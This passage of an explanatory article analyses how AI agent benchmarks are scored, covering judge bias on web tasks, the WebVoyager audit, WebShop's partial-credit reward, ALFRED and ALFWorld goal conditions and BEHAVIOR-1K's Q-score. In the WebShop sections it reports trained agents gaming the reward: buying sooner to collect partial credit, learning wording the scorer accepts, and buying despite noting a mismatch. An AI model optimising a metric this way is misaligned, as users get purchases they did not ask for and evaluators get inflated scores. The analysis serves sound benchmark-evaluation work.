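Small differences between agents are therefore hard to interpret. With Qwen3.5-27B as the agents' model, StructAgent completed 52.3% of Wu and colleagues' web tasks and the next-best agent, Agent S3, completed 51.7%. That lead of 0.6 percentage points is much smaller than the bias Wu and colleagues measured in their judge.

### The Emergence WebVoyager audit

A better judge can't settle what an unclear task means. For *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026), two annotators reviewed all 643 WebVoyager tasks. One instruction was to "book" a highly rated hotel near the Louvre, though the apparent intention was only to find one. An agent that stopped before paying might pass with one annotator and fail with another.

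The instructions also didn't require the agent to stay on the intended website, so it could use a search engine if the site was difficult. More than 75 tasks contained fixed dates, many of which had passed. Testers had replaced these dates in different ways, and a later date can make a task harder because the agent has to click through more months of a calendar.

In March 2026, Akkil and colleagues released a revised set of 535 tasks with fixed rules:

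- Every task names the website, and an agent that finishes the task elsewhere fails.
- A script fills in dates relative to the day of the test. A hotel stay might start 20 days later and end 24 days later.
- A person may step in only to solve a CAPTCHA (a test meant to block automated visitors) on a site that the task requires.
- The tester may repeat an episode only if the cause of failure was external, such as a website outage. Mistakes and software bugs in the agent count as failures.
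- Two researchers judge each episode using written criteria for that task, including acceptable variations of the answer.

The two researchers agreed on 95.9% of their verdicts. This suggests that clear instructions and criteria remove much disagreement, although two people who follow the same criteria can make the same mistake.

Operator completed 68.6% of the revised tasks, compared with the 87% that OpenAI had reported on WebVoyager. Its success rate ranged from 35% on Booking.com to 100% on Apple's website.

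Stricter judging may account for some of the 18-point gap, but much else changed too. Akkil and colleagues removed easy tasks, such as finding the men's 100-metre world record, added harder ones, and gave each website the same number of tasks, apart from a larger set for search engines. OpenAI left out an unknown number of tasks, and its judging method is also unknown. The websites and Operator itself may have changed between the tests, and some sites show different pages in different countries.

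By a rough calculation, the change of tasks could explain only part of the drop in Operator's score. About 15% of the original tasks were easy. If Operator passed all of these, it must have passed about 85% of the others to score 87% overall. About 10% of the revised tasks need deeper reasoning or more complex navigation. If Operator failed all of those and still passed 85% of the rest, it would score about 76%. Even under these extreme assumptions, the new website rule, the other changes and the judging would have to explain nearly 8 points.

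Most of the audit's researchers work at Emergence AI, which also developed Agent-E, a competing agent. This is a reason for an independent team to repeat the audit, and they could do so using the published tasks and rules.

### Current scores and their judges

Developers now report scores on Online-Mind2Web far above those of 2025, but they use different judges. The benchmark's maintainers at OSU NLP Group keep separate leaderboards for human and automatic evaluation.

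| Agent | Success rate | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Blink | 100% | People at Careerflow, an evaluation firm |
| Browser Use Cloud (bu-max) | 97% | Browser Use's own model judge |
| GPT-5.4 | 93% | Unpublished, according to Browser Use |
| GPT-5, tested by Rosset and colleagues | 62.0% | WebJudge |
| GPT-5, same episodes | 48.6% | Universal Verifier |

Blink has the highest score, 100%, which its developer announced in February 2026. The evaluator was Careerflow, the benchmark's official partner for human evaluation. According to Careerflow's *Submit Your Agent for Evaluation*, the firm's reviewers attach evidence to every verdict, and a further quality check resolves disagreements. Careerflow's evaluation is stronger support than a developer's own verdict, but Blink's developer chose the evaluator. The score is also correct only if the reviewers missed no failures, and Rosset and colleagues'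 annotators seem to have missed some.

Browser Use publishes the data behind its 97%. In its comparison table, it also lists GPT-5.4's 93% and notes that OpenAI released neither the judge nor the results for individual tasks. Browser Use instructs its judge model to compare the agent's final response with the task, according to a copy of its repository on GitTeam. An agent that reports finding nothing can pass if it searched thoroughly, but an empty response fails. WebJudge ignores the final response, so either judge can pass an episode that the other fails.

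Zunic, a co-founder of Browser Use, writes that a judge should give the same verdict when it evaluates an episode twice and apply the same standard to every agent. This consistency makes comparisons fairer, but a consistent judge can still be too lenient. Comparing its verdicts with human labels would show whether it is.

The top scores can't be compared directly with WebJudge's. On Rosset and colleagues' Online-Mind2Web sample, WebJudge with o4-mini passed 88% of the real successes. At that rate, by the error formula, an agent that completed every task would score about 88%, below the 97% that Browser Use reports with its own judge.

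The two GPT-5 rows differ only in the judge, and the score is 13.4 points lower with the Universal Verifier (48.6%) than with the other judge (62.0%). But the Universal Verifier also makes mistakes. It missed 31% of the real successes in the human-labelled sample, so GPT-5's true success rate could be higher than 48.6%.

Some published scores are much lower. Princeton's leaderboard, *Online Mind2Web*, lists 42.3% for its best agent, SeeAct with GPT-5, but Princeton has stopped adding new models. The best research agent in *Back to Basics* (2026), from October, scored 33.9%. These results come from different models, harnesses and evaluations, so they don't contradict the developers' figures.

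Lists compiled by companies are useful for finding results but need checking against the original reports. Steel.dev gives 90% for an agent called TinyFish, while Browser Use's table gives 81%. Steel.dev also lists two scores for Yutori's Navigator agent, 78.7% from human evaluation and 64.7% from WebJudge. If Steel.dev's figures are right, Claude 4.0 scores higher than Claude 4.5 under human evaluation (61.0% to 55.0%) but lower under WebJudge (47.7% to 59.3%).

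## What does a partial-credit score reward in a shopping task?

WebJudge and WebArena's checkers return only success or failure, so an agent that buys the right jacket in the wrong size gets the same result as one that buys nothing. WebShop distinguishes these cases with a reward between 0 and 1. Papers usually report the success rate alongside the task score, which is the average reward multiplied by 100. One agent can have a higher task score than another but a lower success rate.

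### How WebShop calculates the reward

A WebShop instruction can contain three kinds of requirement. Attributes are properties of the product, such as "waterproof". Options are choices the buyer makes on the product page, such as a size or colour. The third kind is a price limit. When the agent presses Buy, a program calculates

reward = type factor × (matched attributes + matched options + price point) / (requested attributes + requested options + 1)

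A product earns 1 point for price if it is within the price limit and 0 if it isn't. The extra 1 in the denominator is for the price requirement. The type factor lowers the reward for buying the wrong kind of product.

Suppose the user wants a waterproof, lightweight jacket in medium for under $60. This request has two attributes, one option and a price limit, so the denominator of the score is 4.

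| Purchase | Calculation | Reward | Success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right jacket in medium | 1 × (2 + 1 + 1) / 4 | 1 | Yes |
| The right jacket in large | 1 × (2 + 0 + 1) / 4 | 0.75 | No |
| A heavy cotton jacket in large, within budget | 1 × (0 + 0 + 1) / 4 | 0.25 | No |
| A waterproof, lightweight tent, within budget, with a type factor of 0.1 | 0.1 × (2 + 0 + 1) / 4 | 0.075 | No |
| Nothing | No purchase | 0 | No |

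The point for staying within the price limit is easy to earn, because the limit is always higher than the price of the product the instruction describes. When Yao and colleagues tried 100 of the instructions on Amazon, even a rule that bought the first search result stayed within the limit 90% of the time.

Every requirement has equal weight, so how much a wrong size lowers the score depends on how many other requirements there are. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, describe an agent that had to buy a men's shirt in purple and extra small, but bought one that came in neither that colour nor that size. It scored 0.727, or 8/11, which fits the instruction's 11 requirements (seven attributes, three options and a price limit). Three of the attributes were "polyester heathers", "heathers cotton" and "cotton heather",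 so the fabric counted three times as much as the size.

### The type factor and the hidden attributes

The type factor compares the purchase with the target, the product a crowd worker based the instruction on. Without it, butter could earn a high reward when the user wanted plant-based meat, since both may be non-GMO, cruelty-free and sold in packs of two. The program compares the two products' Amazon categories and the nouns in their titles. The factor is 0 if the titles share no nouns and 0.1 if they share very few. Otherwise it is 0.5 or 1.

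The paper's condition for a factor of 0.5 appears to be a misprint, because the target product itself would meet it. The intended factor is probably 0.5 for a poor match of title and categories, and 1 for a better one.

The factor can also penalise a product of the right kind. One instruction asked for a lead-free birthday cake jar candle, and a worker who bought a product listed as "Happy Birthday Candle" received a reward of 0.03. With so few requirements, only a type factor of 0.1 could make the reward that low, so the program must have treated the two candles as different kinds of product.

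Yao and colleagues found the attributes by using a program to pick out two-word phrases unusually characteristic of a product's title and description. They reviewed the top 200 phrases in each category, removed unusable ones such as "oz ml", and kept 670 attributes in total. The agent can read a product's description but can't see its list of attributes. It also has to interpret the instruction, in which a worker may have written "good in rain weather" for "waterproof".

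A product other than the target can earn 1 if it meets every requirement and has a type factor of 1. An agent can also earn 1 without identifying the product as a match. In another episode that Liu and colleagues recorded, an agent looking for makeup palettes wrote that the results didn't match its goal, pressed Buy anyway and earned 1.

### How the score and the success rate can disagree

Suppose agent A always buys the right product in the wrong size and earns 0.75 on every task. Its task score is 75 and its success rate is 0%. Agent B earns 1 on 60% of tasks and 0 on the rest, for a task score of 60 and a success rate of 60%. The task score ranks A higher, although A never buys what the user asked for.

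Let *p* be the success rate and *m* the average reward on failed tasks. Then

task score / 100 = p + (1 − p) m

so a high score can come from many successes or from failures that earn a lot of partial credit. Rearranging gives m = (score / 100 − p) / (1 − p), which readers can calculate from any paper that reports both numbers.

In *T²PO*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) report a real reversal. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on example episodes and compared it with larger models that had no WebShop training. The last column is calculated from the other two.

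| Agent | Task score | Success rate | Average reward on failed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 70.9 | 26.6% | 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.6 | 39.8% | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o | 31.8 | 23.7% | 0.11 |

The fine-tuned model scored 25 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4 but completed far fewer tasks. Its failures were mostly purchases that met some of the requirements. Claude's failures earned so little credit that many probably ended without a purchase, since the set-up allowed only 15 steps.

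### What the 2022 baselines show

The original WebShop paper included a baseline that pastes the whole instruction into the search box and buys the first result without choosing any options. It scored 45.6 and completed 9.6% of the tasks. *Grounded Language Agent for Product Search via Intelligent Web Interactions* (Fereidouni, Mosharrof and Siddique, 2024) later added an agent that acts at random.

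| Agent | Task score | Success rate | Average reward on failed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions (2024) | 33.7 | 6.8% | 0.29 |
| First search result | 45.6 | 9.6% | 0.40 |
| Agent trained to imitate people | 59.9 | 29.1% | 0.43 |
| The same agent after reinforcement learning | 62.4 | 28.7% | 0.47 |
| Human experts | 82.1 | 59.6% | 0.56 |

Even the simple baseline therefore gets a task score well above zero. Much of that score comes from the search engine, because a product whose text resembles the instruction is often the right type and has some of the right attributes. The baseline never chooses an option, so its complete successes presumably come from instructions that don't ask for one.

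This floor makes weak agents look closer to people than they are. The best-scoring agent of 2022 reached 76% of the experts' score but only 48% of their success rate. It closed 46% of the gap between the first-result baseline and the experts in score, and 38% in success rate.

The floor also makes a middling score hard to interpret. In 2026, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 45.6, the same as the first-result baseline, but completed four times as many tasks. GPT-4o scored slightly lower than the random agent but completed more than three times as many tasks. These results come from papers with different set-ups, but the differences in success rate are large.

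### How good is the human benchmark?

The human experts' 59.6% is a poor estimate of the highest possible success rate because some of their failures were careless. Yao and colleagues describe workers who ran one search and bought the first product they opened, even when it lacked the requested options. The best worker completed 69.5% of tasks. The weakest completed 10% and scored 45.8, almost the same as the first-result baseline's score.

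Other failures came from the scoring program, which requires close matches in wording. Yao and colleagues rescored 100 expert purchases by hand, accepting synonyms such as "easy carry" for "lightweight", and the average score rose from 81.5 to 89.9. Strict matching therefore accounted for nearly half of the 18.5 points that the experts lost. The same rescoring raised the average workers' score only from 74.9 to 76.3. Because the hand-scoring mainly relaxed the matching rules, it was unlikely to find purchases that had earned too much. The paper gives no rescored success rate, so the effect on the 59.6% is unknown.

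The instructions are also noisy. Some attributes are vague, such as "easy to use", and some options are obscure, such as "d17(dedicated right, back)". Wang and colleagues quote one instruction for a men's shirt with the fit type "women".

A further experiment separates searching from choosing. Yao and colleagues built a program with access to the hidden attributes and rewards. It used the experts' final search queries, tried every product and combination of options in the results, and bought the best one, succeeding on 87.8% of tasks. The experts' search results therefore contained a fully acceptable purchase much more often than the experts made one. The 28-point gap between the program and the experts combines human mistakes with requirements that people had no reliable way to check.

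Agents have since passed the human figure. Wang and colleagues' best agent, trained in WebShop with their T²PO method, reached 82.4%. The score shows the agent is very good at finding purchases that satisfy WebShop's program. It is weaker evidence that the agent shops better than a careful person, because a trained agent can learn which wording the program accepts.

### The case for partial credit

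Partial credit makes it possible to compare failures more finely. *SHARPO* (2026) gives the example of two shirts that are both within budget. The first has the right material and colour but the wrong size, while the second has the wrong material, colour and size. If the four requirements count equally, the first earns 0.75 and the second 0.25. Both count as failures in the success rate, although the first agent was much closer to completing the task.

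Itemised credit can also help a developer find what went wrong. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) prints the feedback for a purchase that scored 0.4. The type factor was 1, half the attributes matched and none of the options did. Two attributes, two options and an acceptable price would give this score: (1 + 0 + 1) / 5 = 0.4. The developer can see that the agent found the right kind of product but then failed to select the options.

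The other main benefit of partial credit is in training. Reinforcement learning makes the actions that led to higher rewards more likely. A common method, GRPO, has the agent attempt the same task several times and compares each reward with the group's average. If all the attempts fail and failure always earns 0, every reward equals the average and the agent learns nothing from the group. *VH-GPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a frequent problem early in training.

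With partial credit, four failed attempts might earn 0.25, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.75. The average is 0.5, so training favours the last attempt. This helps if the agent first learns to find the right jacket and later learns to choose the size. But it also rewards buying the jacket in the wrong size, and the agent may never learn to choose the right one.

### The case against it

The reward measures how many requirements a purchase meets, but a purchase that meets most of them can still be useless. Someone who wears extra small can't wear the shirt that earned 0.727. The formula can't treat any requirement as essential except the product type.

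Any purchase with some matching features also scores higher than no purchase. A real customer would often prefer to buy nothing, because an unsuitable product costs money and has to be returned. A low score can therefore reflect caution as well as incompetence, since an agent that looks carefully, finds nothing suitable and stops earns 0, while one that buys the first jacket within budget earns at least 0.25 in the earlier example.

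### Training on the test metric

Using the same reward for training and testing makes a higher score harder to interpret. In the 2022 experiments, reinforcement learning on WebShop's reward raised the agent's score from 59.9 to 62.4, but its success rate fell from 29.1% to 28.7%, a drop too small to mean much. The agent's behaviour changed more clearly. The average episode fell from 9.4 pages to 4.8, and the share of requested options that the agent matched fell from 45.2% to 38.9%, but it matched more attributes and stayed within budget more often. The agent had learned to buy sooner, which gained it more partial credit than it lost by missing options.

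The same thing happened when Yao and colleagues tested the agents on Amazon and scored 100 episodes by hand. After reinforcement learning, the overall score rose from 61.5 to 65.9, while the success rate fell from 27% to 25% and the option score from 53.7 to 47.0.

Training on partial credit doesn't always have this effect. Fereidouni and colleagues trained a small language model to imitate people and then trained it on WebShop's reward. The second stage raised its score from 66.6 to 76.9 and its success rate from 37.1% to 49.6%. These results were close to those of LASER, an agent that used GPT-4 without training on the reward and scored 75.6 with a success rate of 50.0%.

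On eBay, LASER did better than the trained agent, with a score of 83.6 against 78.4 and a success rate of 56% against 53%. The sample was only 100 instructions, so the difference may be chance, but we would expect it if some of the trained agent's skill were specific to WebShop. Testing on another site can show whether an agent's skill carries over, which a higher WebShop score can't.

Another approach is to use partial credit only for evaluation. Li and colleagues report both measures, but give a training reward only when the WebShop reward is 1. When every attempt in a group fails, a stronger model takes over partway through a failed attempt and hands control back once the agent can finish alone. This raised the success rate of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 71.6% to 77.3%.

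### A stricter reward, reported in parts

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ShopSimulator*, compared two training rewards directly. Their simulated shop uses products from Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. One reward adds up the matched requirements as WebShop does. The other multiplies the parts:

strict reward = category match × share of attributes matched × share of options matched × price point

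The right jacket in the wrong size earns 0.75 under the first formula and 0 under the second, because none of the requested options match. A product that lacks one of several requested attributes still earns some credit, so the strict reward is less severe than pass or fail.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with each reward in four settings. In some, a simulated customer answered questions or the agent received a profile of the customer's preferences. All scores in the table use the additive formula.

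| Setting | Trained on additive reward: score | Success rate | Trained on strict reward: score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single request | 59.3 | 28.1% | 62.5 | 30.2% |
| Conversation | 49.6 | 18.6% | 53.9 | 22.3% |
| Single request with profile | 66.9 | 33.0% | 69.1 | 38.4% |
| Conversation with profile | 63.2 | 28.4% | 64.0 | 28.3% |

Training with the strict reward produced a higher success rate in three settings and almost the same rate in the fourth. In all four, it also produced a higher additive score, which is the test metric, than training directly on that score did.

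The paper also reports the parts of the reward separately, along with the share of episodes in which the agent chose a product at all. The most successful training combined imitation with the strict reward. For single requests, it raised the score from 38.9 to 67.0 and the success rate from 14.1% to 38.9%. But the untrained model had chosen a product in only 60.7% of episodes, compared with 96.8% after training. Dividing each result by the share of completed purchases shows how good those purchases were:

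| Average per completed purchase | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Task score | 64.1 | 69.2 |
| Success rate | 23.3% | 40.2% |
| Attributes matched | 66.8% | 70.5% |
| Options matched | 30.9% | 48.8% |
| Within the price limit | 92.5% | 88.8% |

If the untrained model had bought something in 96.8% of its episodes, with purchases of the same quality, its task score would have been about 62. So roughly 23 of the 28 points gained in the task score came from buying something more often. By the same calculation, only about 8 of the 25 points gained in the success rate came from more frequent purchases. The other 17 came from better purchases, mainly because the agent chose the right options more often.

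## How is success computed in a simulated home?

WebShop gives credit for each requirement a purchase meets. Household benchmarks use *goal conditions* in a similar way. A goal condition is a fact that must be true at the end of an episode, such as a bowl being clean or a door being shut. The simulator records the position and state of every object, so a program can check these facts directly instead of comparing texts. Benchmarks differ in how they turn the facts into a score and in how much of the physical work they leave to the agent.

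### Goal conditions in ALFRED

Shridhar and colleagues score each ALFRED episode in two ways:

task success = 1 if every goal condition holds at the end, and 0 otherwise

goal-condition success = goal conditions met / goal conditions in the task

One of their examples is the task "Put a hot potato slice on the counter", which has four conditions:

1. There is a sliced potato.
2. A potato slice is hot.
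3. A potato slice is on a counter top.
4. The same slice is both hot and on a counter top.

An agent that slices a potato and puts a cold slice on the counter meets the first and third conditions, so it scores 2/4, or 50%. The fourth condition is needed because an agent could heat one slice and put a different, cold slice on the counter. That agent meets the other three conditions and scores 75%, but its task success is 0.

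Because the conditions overlap, some steps add more to the score than others. An agent that does the steps in order scores 25% after slicing the potato, 50% after heating a slice and 100% after putting that slice on the counter. ALFRED tasks have 2.55 goal conditions on average, so an agent that misses one often loses a third or a half of the score.

An agent can also meet some conditions without understanding the task. In the 2019 experiments, a model that received no instructions still averaged 6.6% goal-condition success in unfamiliar rooms by handling objects it knew from training. The most complete model, which received the instructions, averaged 7.0%, and people averaged 94.5%.

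### Weighting by path length

Two agents can both put a hot slice on the counter, one directly and the other after wandering around the kitchen. To distinguish them, Shridhar and colleagues also report a weighted version of each measure:

weighted score = s × L* / max(L*, L)

Here *s* is the task success or goal-condition success, *L* is the number of actions the agent took, and *L** is the number in an expert demonstration of the same task. Suppose the demonstration takes 50 actions, the average in ALFRED, and the agent finishes in 80 because it first walks to the wrong side of the kitchen.

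| Episode | Actions | Task success | Weighted | Goal-condition success | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 50 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| With the detour | 80 | 1 | 0.625 | 1 | 0.625 |
| With the detour, slice never heated | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3125 |
| Shorter route than the demonstration | 40 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The detour lowers the score by 37.5%. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the demonstration gets half credit. Because the denominator uses a maximum, a route shorter than the demonstration earns no bonus.

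The comparison with the demonstration is a little unfair because the demonstrations contain no searching. A planning program with complete knowledge of the room produced them. An agent that has to open three drawers to find a knife loses credit even if it searched sensibly. Weighting lowered people's success rate only from 91.0% to 85.8%, so their successful episodes had an average weight of 0.94. They had step-by-step instructions, which probably saved them much of the search.

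### What ALFWorld's text version removes

ALFWorld papers usually report only whether the agent won each game, without ALFRED's partial credit.

The conversion to text also removes most of the physical work. ALFRED's agent has five actions for moving and looking around, such as stepping ahead or turning, and seven for handling objects. In ALFWorld, the command "go to cabinet 6" takes the agent all the way there, and the text names every object the agent finds, so it doesn't have to interpret images or mark pixels.

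The text commands largely handle walking and picking up objects for the agent, and Shridhar and colleagues' tests of single steps show how much difference this could make. They moved an agent through the expert demonstration up to a given step, then let it attempt that step alone. In unfamiliar rooms, their 2019 model scored 22% on walking to the right place and 21% on picking up the right object, but 89% on heating and 92% on cooling (all weighted by path length).

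ALFWorld's text games are harder than ALFRED in one respect. They state only the goal, so the agent has to work out where to look, while ALFRED's instructions describe each step. ALFWorld leaves out one of ALFRED's seven task types, in which the agent puts an object in or on another movable object and then places both.

Unlike an ALFRED agent, an ALFWorld agent doesn't need to recognise when it has finished, because the game ends as soon as the goal is met. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) measures this ability separately. Its agents must end each episode with a report, which the program compares with the true state of the room. The benchmark gives one success rate for reaching the goal and another for also reporting it correctly. An agent that puts a bowl away as instructed but runs out of steps before reporting counts towards the first rate only.

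A high ALFWorld score is therefore weak evidence that an agent could do the same chores from camera images, and shortcuts in the games make that evidence even weaker.

### Averaging over ALFWorld's categories

ALFWorld's 134 unseen games fall into six categories of unequal size, so researchers can again either pool all the games (the *pooled rate*) or give each category equal weight (the *category average*). Suppose an agent wins half the Look games, in which it must examine an object under a lamp, and 8 of the 17 games that involve two objects, but wins everything else:

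| Category | Games | Wins | Success rate | Effect of one game on the category average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick (place one object) | 24 | 24 | 100% | 0.69 points |
| Look | 18 | 9 | 50% | 0.93 points |
| Clean | 31 | 31 | 100% | 0.54 points |
| Heat | 23 | 23 | 100% | 0.72 points |
| Cool | 21 | 21 | 100% | 0.79 points |
| Pick two | 17 | 8 | 47.1% | 0.98 points |

The pooled rate is 116/134, or 86.6%. The category average is (100 + 50 + 100 + 100 + 100 + 47.1) / 6, or 82.8%. The category average is lower because the agent's failures are in the two smallest categories, where each game has the most weight in that average.

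If the agent had instead lost 18 Clean games and won all the others, the pooled rate would still be 86.6%, but the category average would be 90.3%. The choice of average can therefore raise or lower a score by several points. The pooled rate estimates how often the agent wins a game from this set. The category average is more useful if each kind of chore matters equally.

Papers sometimes mix the two averages. *ECOS* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for training agents, reports the category average for its own agents. It takes some of the results for competing methods from another paper and keeps whichever average the original sources used. A gap of three or four points in such a table could come from the difference in averaging alone.

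BEHAVIOR avoids this problem by testing the same number of instances of every task, so averaging within each task and then across tasks gives the same result as pooling all the episodes.

### BEHAVIOR-1K's goal language

BEHAVIOR-1K's designers write each activity in the Behavior Domain Definition Language (BDDL). A BDDL file lists the task's objects, their initial states and the conditions that must hold at the end (Rasouli, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*). A condition can describe one object ("the fridge is closed") or a relation between two ("the jar is inside the cabinet").

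In one of their examples, a robot has to put three appliances in a kitchen cabinet and close it. In simplified form, the goal is:

- inside(appliance 1, cabinet)
- inside(appliance 2, cabinet)
- inside(appliance 3, cabinet)
- closed(cabinet)

The *Q-score* is the share of these conditions that hold at the end. A robot that puts all three appliances away but leaves the cabinet open scores 3/4, or 0.75.

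Some goals can be met in more than one way, and BDDL expresses each way as a separate clause. The evaluator calculates the share of conditions met in each clause and uses the highest:

Q = the largest value, over all clauses, of (conditions met in the clause / conditions in the clause)

Suppose the robot must store both jars in the fridge or both in a cupboard, and close whichever it uses. It puts one jar in the fridge and closes it, then puts the other in the cupboard and leaves it open. It has met two of the three conditions in the fridge clause and one of the three in the cupboard clause. Its Q-score is 2/3, the higher of the two fractions, because credit from different clauses isn't added together.

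The formula in the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Evaluation and Rules* divides the number of conditions that hold at the end by the total number, and the rules don't mention subtracting conditions that were already true at the start. Read literally, the formula gives 0.25 to a robot that never moves if the kitchen cabinet starts closed, and 0 to a robot that opens the cabinet, fails to lift anything and leaves it open.

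Four teams have a Q-score of exactly 0 on the BEHAVIOR Challenge's 2025 *Challenge Leaderboard*, which covers 50 tasks. If many goals included conditions that were true from the start, even a robot that achieved nothing should have scored above 0. This suggests that such conditions are rare or that the evaluator gives no credit for them, although some of these teams may not have submitted results for every task.

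Every condition has the same weight, so closing the cabinet counts as much as finding, lifting and placing an appliance. The Q-score also doesn't depend on how the robot reached the final state. Rasouli and colleagues propose a stricter version that gives no credit for an object that the robot dropped, mishandled or left tilted by more than 30 degrees. If the robot dropped one of the three appliances on the way to the cabinet, the kitchen score would fall from 0.75 to 0.5.

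A second version adds a condition for each supporting object, such as a chopping board. In the paper's example, the robot met four of six conditions in a food-storage task, for a Q-score of 0.67. It left the food box undamaged but dropped the chopping board, so the new score is (4 + 1) / (6 + 2), or 0.63. Dropping the board lowers the score only slightly because the undamaged box earns a point.

### The gap between Q-score and full success

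The organisers rank entries by Q-score because it gives credit for progress on unfinished tasks. They consider it a smoother and more reliable way to compare robots than the success rate. This is a good argument when success is rare, as it was in 2025, when the winner, Robot Learning Collective, fully completed only 12.4% of the episodes in the final test.

How entries rank can depend on the measure. On the public test instances in 2025, Robot Learning Collective had the highest Q-score (0.261) but the fourth-highest success rate (11.2%). Comet, NVIDIA Research's entry, had a higher success rate (14.4%) but a lower Q-score (0.183). In the final test, on instances that only the organisers held, Robot Learning Collective led on both measures.

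Success rates have since risen a lot, but they are still well below Q-scores. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system that came second in 2026 had a Q-score of 0.615 and fully completed 41.2% of its episodes in the private test. With 100 tasks and 20 instances of each, that is about 824 successes in 2,000 episodes.

The formula for WebShop's partial credit also works here. Failed episodes have an average Q-score of (0.615 − 0.412) / (1 − 0.412), or 0.35, so on average they met about a third of the goal conditions. Reading the overall Q-score of 0.615 as a 61.5% success rate would overstate the actual rate of 41.2% by about 20 percentage points.

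BEHAVIOR records simulated time, the distance the robot travels and the distance its hands move, but uses them only to break ties. Detours therefore don't lower its Q-score, though they do lower ALFRED's weighted measures.

### Language-model agents and learned policies

The 2026 rules allow any kind of control program that uses only the robot's camera images, depth readings, and joint and motion sensors. Two very different kinds of system are therefore scored on the same scale.

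A *learned policy* is a neural network trained on recorded demonstrations to turn images into movements. The organisers supply 200 demonstrations of each task. Many of these policies are built from a model first trained on images and text, but they aren't language-model agents in the sense used here, because they don't reason in words about what to do next. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry that doesn't read the instruction. It receives a learned code for each of the 100 tasks instead, so nobody could give it a new goal in words.

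A language-model agent reads the task, looks at images and issues commands or writes code to move the robot. In *Robo Harness*, Qu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra this way on all 100 tasks, with one instance of each. It could edit the tools it was given for steps such as planning a grasp, and could write its own. Its mean Q-score was 0.457. Another agent based on GPT-6 Astra, which He and colleagues cite, came from a project called SenseNova. It used notes prepared from the demonstrations and fully completed 37% of the tasks, also with one instance of each.

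Some systems combine a language-model agent with a learned policy. Larchenko and colleagues, who finished ninth, assigned 14 tasks to GPT-6 Astra and left the rest to their learned policy. On those 14, the agent's mean Q-score was 0.639, compared with 0.108 for the policy. They chose the tasks because the agent had done better on them in trials, so the gap doesn't show how the two would compare on all 100.

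*Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a different combination, in which learned policies control the robot while a vision-language model checks for mistakes and suggests corrections.

| System | What controls the robot | Q-score | Full success | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Learned policy | 0.615 | 41.2% | Private, 20 instances per task |
| *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence*, without corrections | Learned policies | 0.604 | 40.6% | Public, 10 per task |
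| The same, with corrections | Learned policies guided by a vision-language model | 0.641 | 45.4% | Public, 10 per task |
| Qu and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | 0.457 | Not given | Their own test, 1 per task |
| Larchenko and colleagues | Learned policy, with GPT-6 Astra on some tasks | 0.446 | 27.3% | Public submission |

Larchenko and colleagues submitted only part of GPT-6 Astra's results. Their policy alone scored 0.392 across all 100 tasks, so using the agent's full results on the 14 tasks would have given a score of about 0.466.

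The best learned policies in the table score higher than the general-purpose agent, but they were trained on thousands of demonstrations of the test tasks. The comparison is also rough because chance can greatly affect results when each task is run for only one episode, and the simulator can give different results on repeated runs.

In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), cooperating agents practised each of six difficult tasks from the 2025 challenge for 128 episodes, and the researchers froze the agents' saved work before the test. The mean Q-score was 46.5%, with task scores ranging from 9% to 100%.

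The time rules affect trained policies and language-model agents differently. The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) limits each episode to one second per permitted simulator step, which includes both the simulator's running time and the program's computation. An episode that exceeds this limit scores 0, even if the robot has already put most of the objects away. The policy from He and colleagues, who avoided language-model agents partly to meet the speed requirement, ran at more than two steps per second. The SenseNova agent needed more than 400 minutes and 70 million tokens per task, including preparation.

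### Separating planning from execution

A jar left on the table lowers the Q-score by the same amount whether the robot forgot it or couldn't grasp it. To find out what went wrong, Rasouli and colleagues asked eight robotics experts to watch 500 recordings of the 2025 winner. Failed grasps were the most common problem, but the robot also made planning mistakes. It sometimes picked up an object in each hand before opening the cabinet they were meant to go in.

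Embodied Agent Interface, a benchmark for language models, tests the reasoning without requiring the model to control a robot. According to the organisers' *EAI Report*, its 2025 challenge measured four abilities, using tasks from BEHAVIOR and another household simulator, VirtualHome:

- **Goal interpretation:** turning an instruction into formal goal conditions.
- **Subgoal decomposition:** breaking the goal into intermediate states.
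- **Action sequencing:** writing a list of actions that achieves the goal.
- **Transition modelling:** predicting what each action changes.

If a model plans to take milk from a closed fridge without opening it first, the benchmark records a *precondition violation*, meaning that something the action requires isn't true yet. An agent in ALFWorld could make the same mistake, see that nothing happened and then open the fridge. A test of written plans therefore penalises some errors that an agent would correct in practice, but misses errors in perception and movement.

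Embodied Agent Interface writes goals in linear temporal logic, which can express order as well as final states. A goal could require the robot to wash a cup before filling it, whereas a check of the final state alone may not show which happened first. Teams in the 2026 challenge receive a weighted overall score, according to Embodied Agent Interface's *EAI Challenge @ CVPR 2026*, so the separate scores are still needed to see which ability is weak.

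*EmbodiedEval* (Cheng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) requires more than a written plan but less than full control. The agent gets images of a 3-D scene and a menu of actions, such as moving to a nearby point or opening a drawer. The simulator carries out the chosen action, and the agent sees the result before choosing again. The agent has 24 steps to finish the task.

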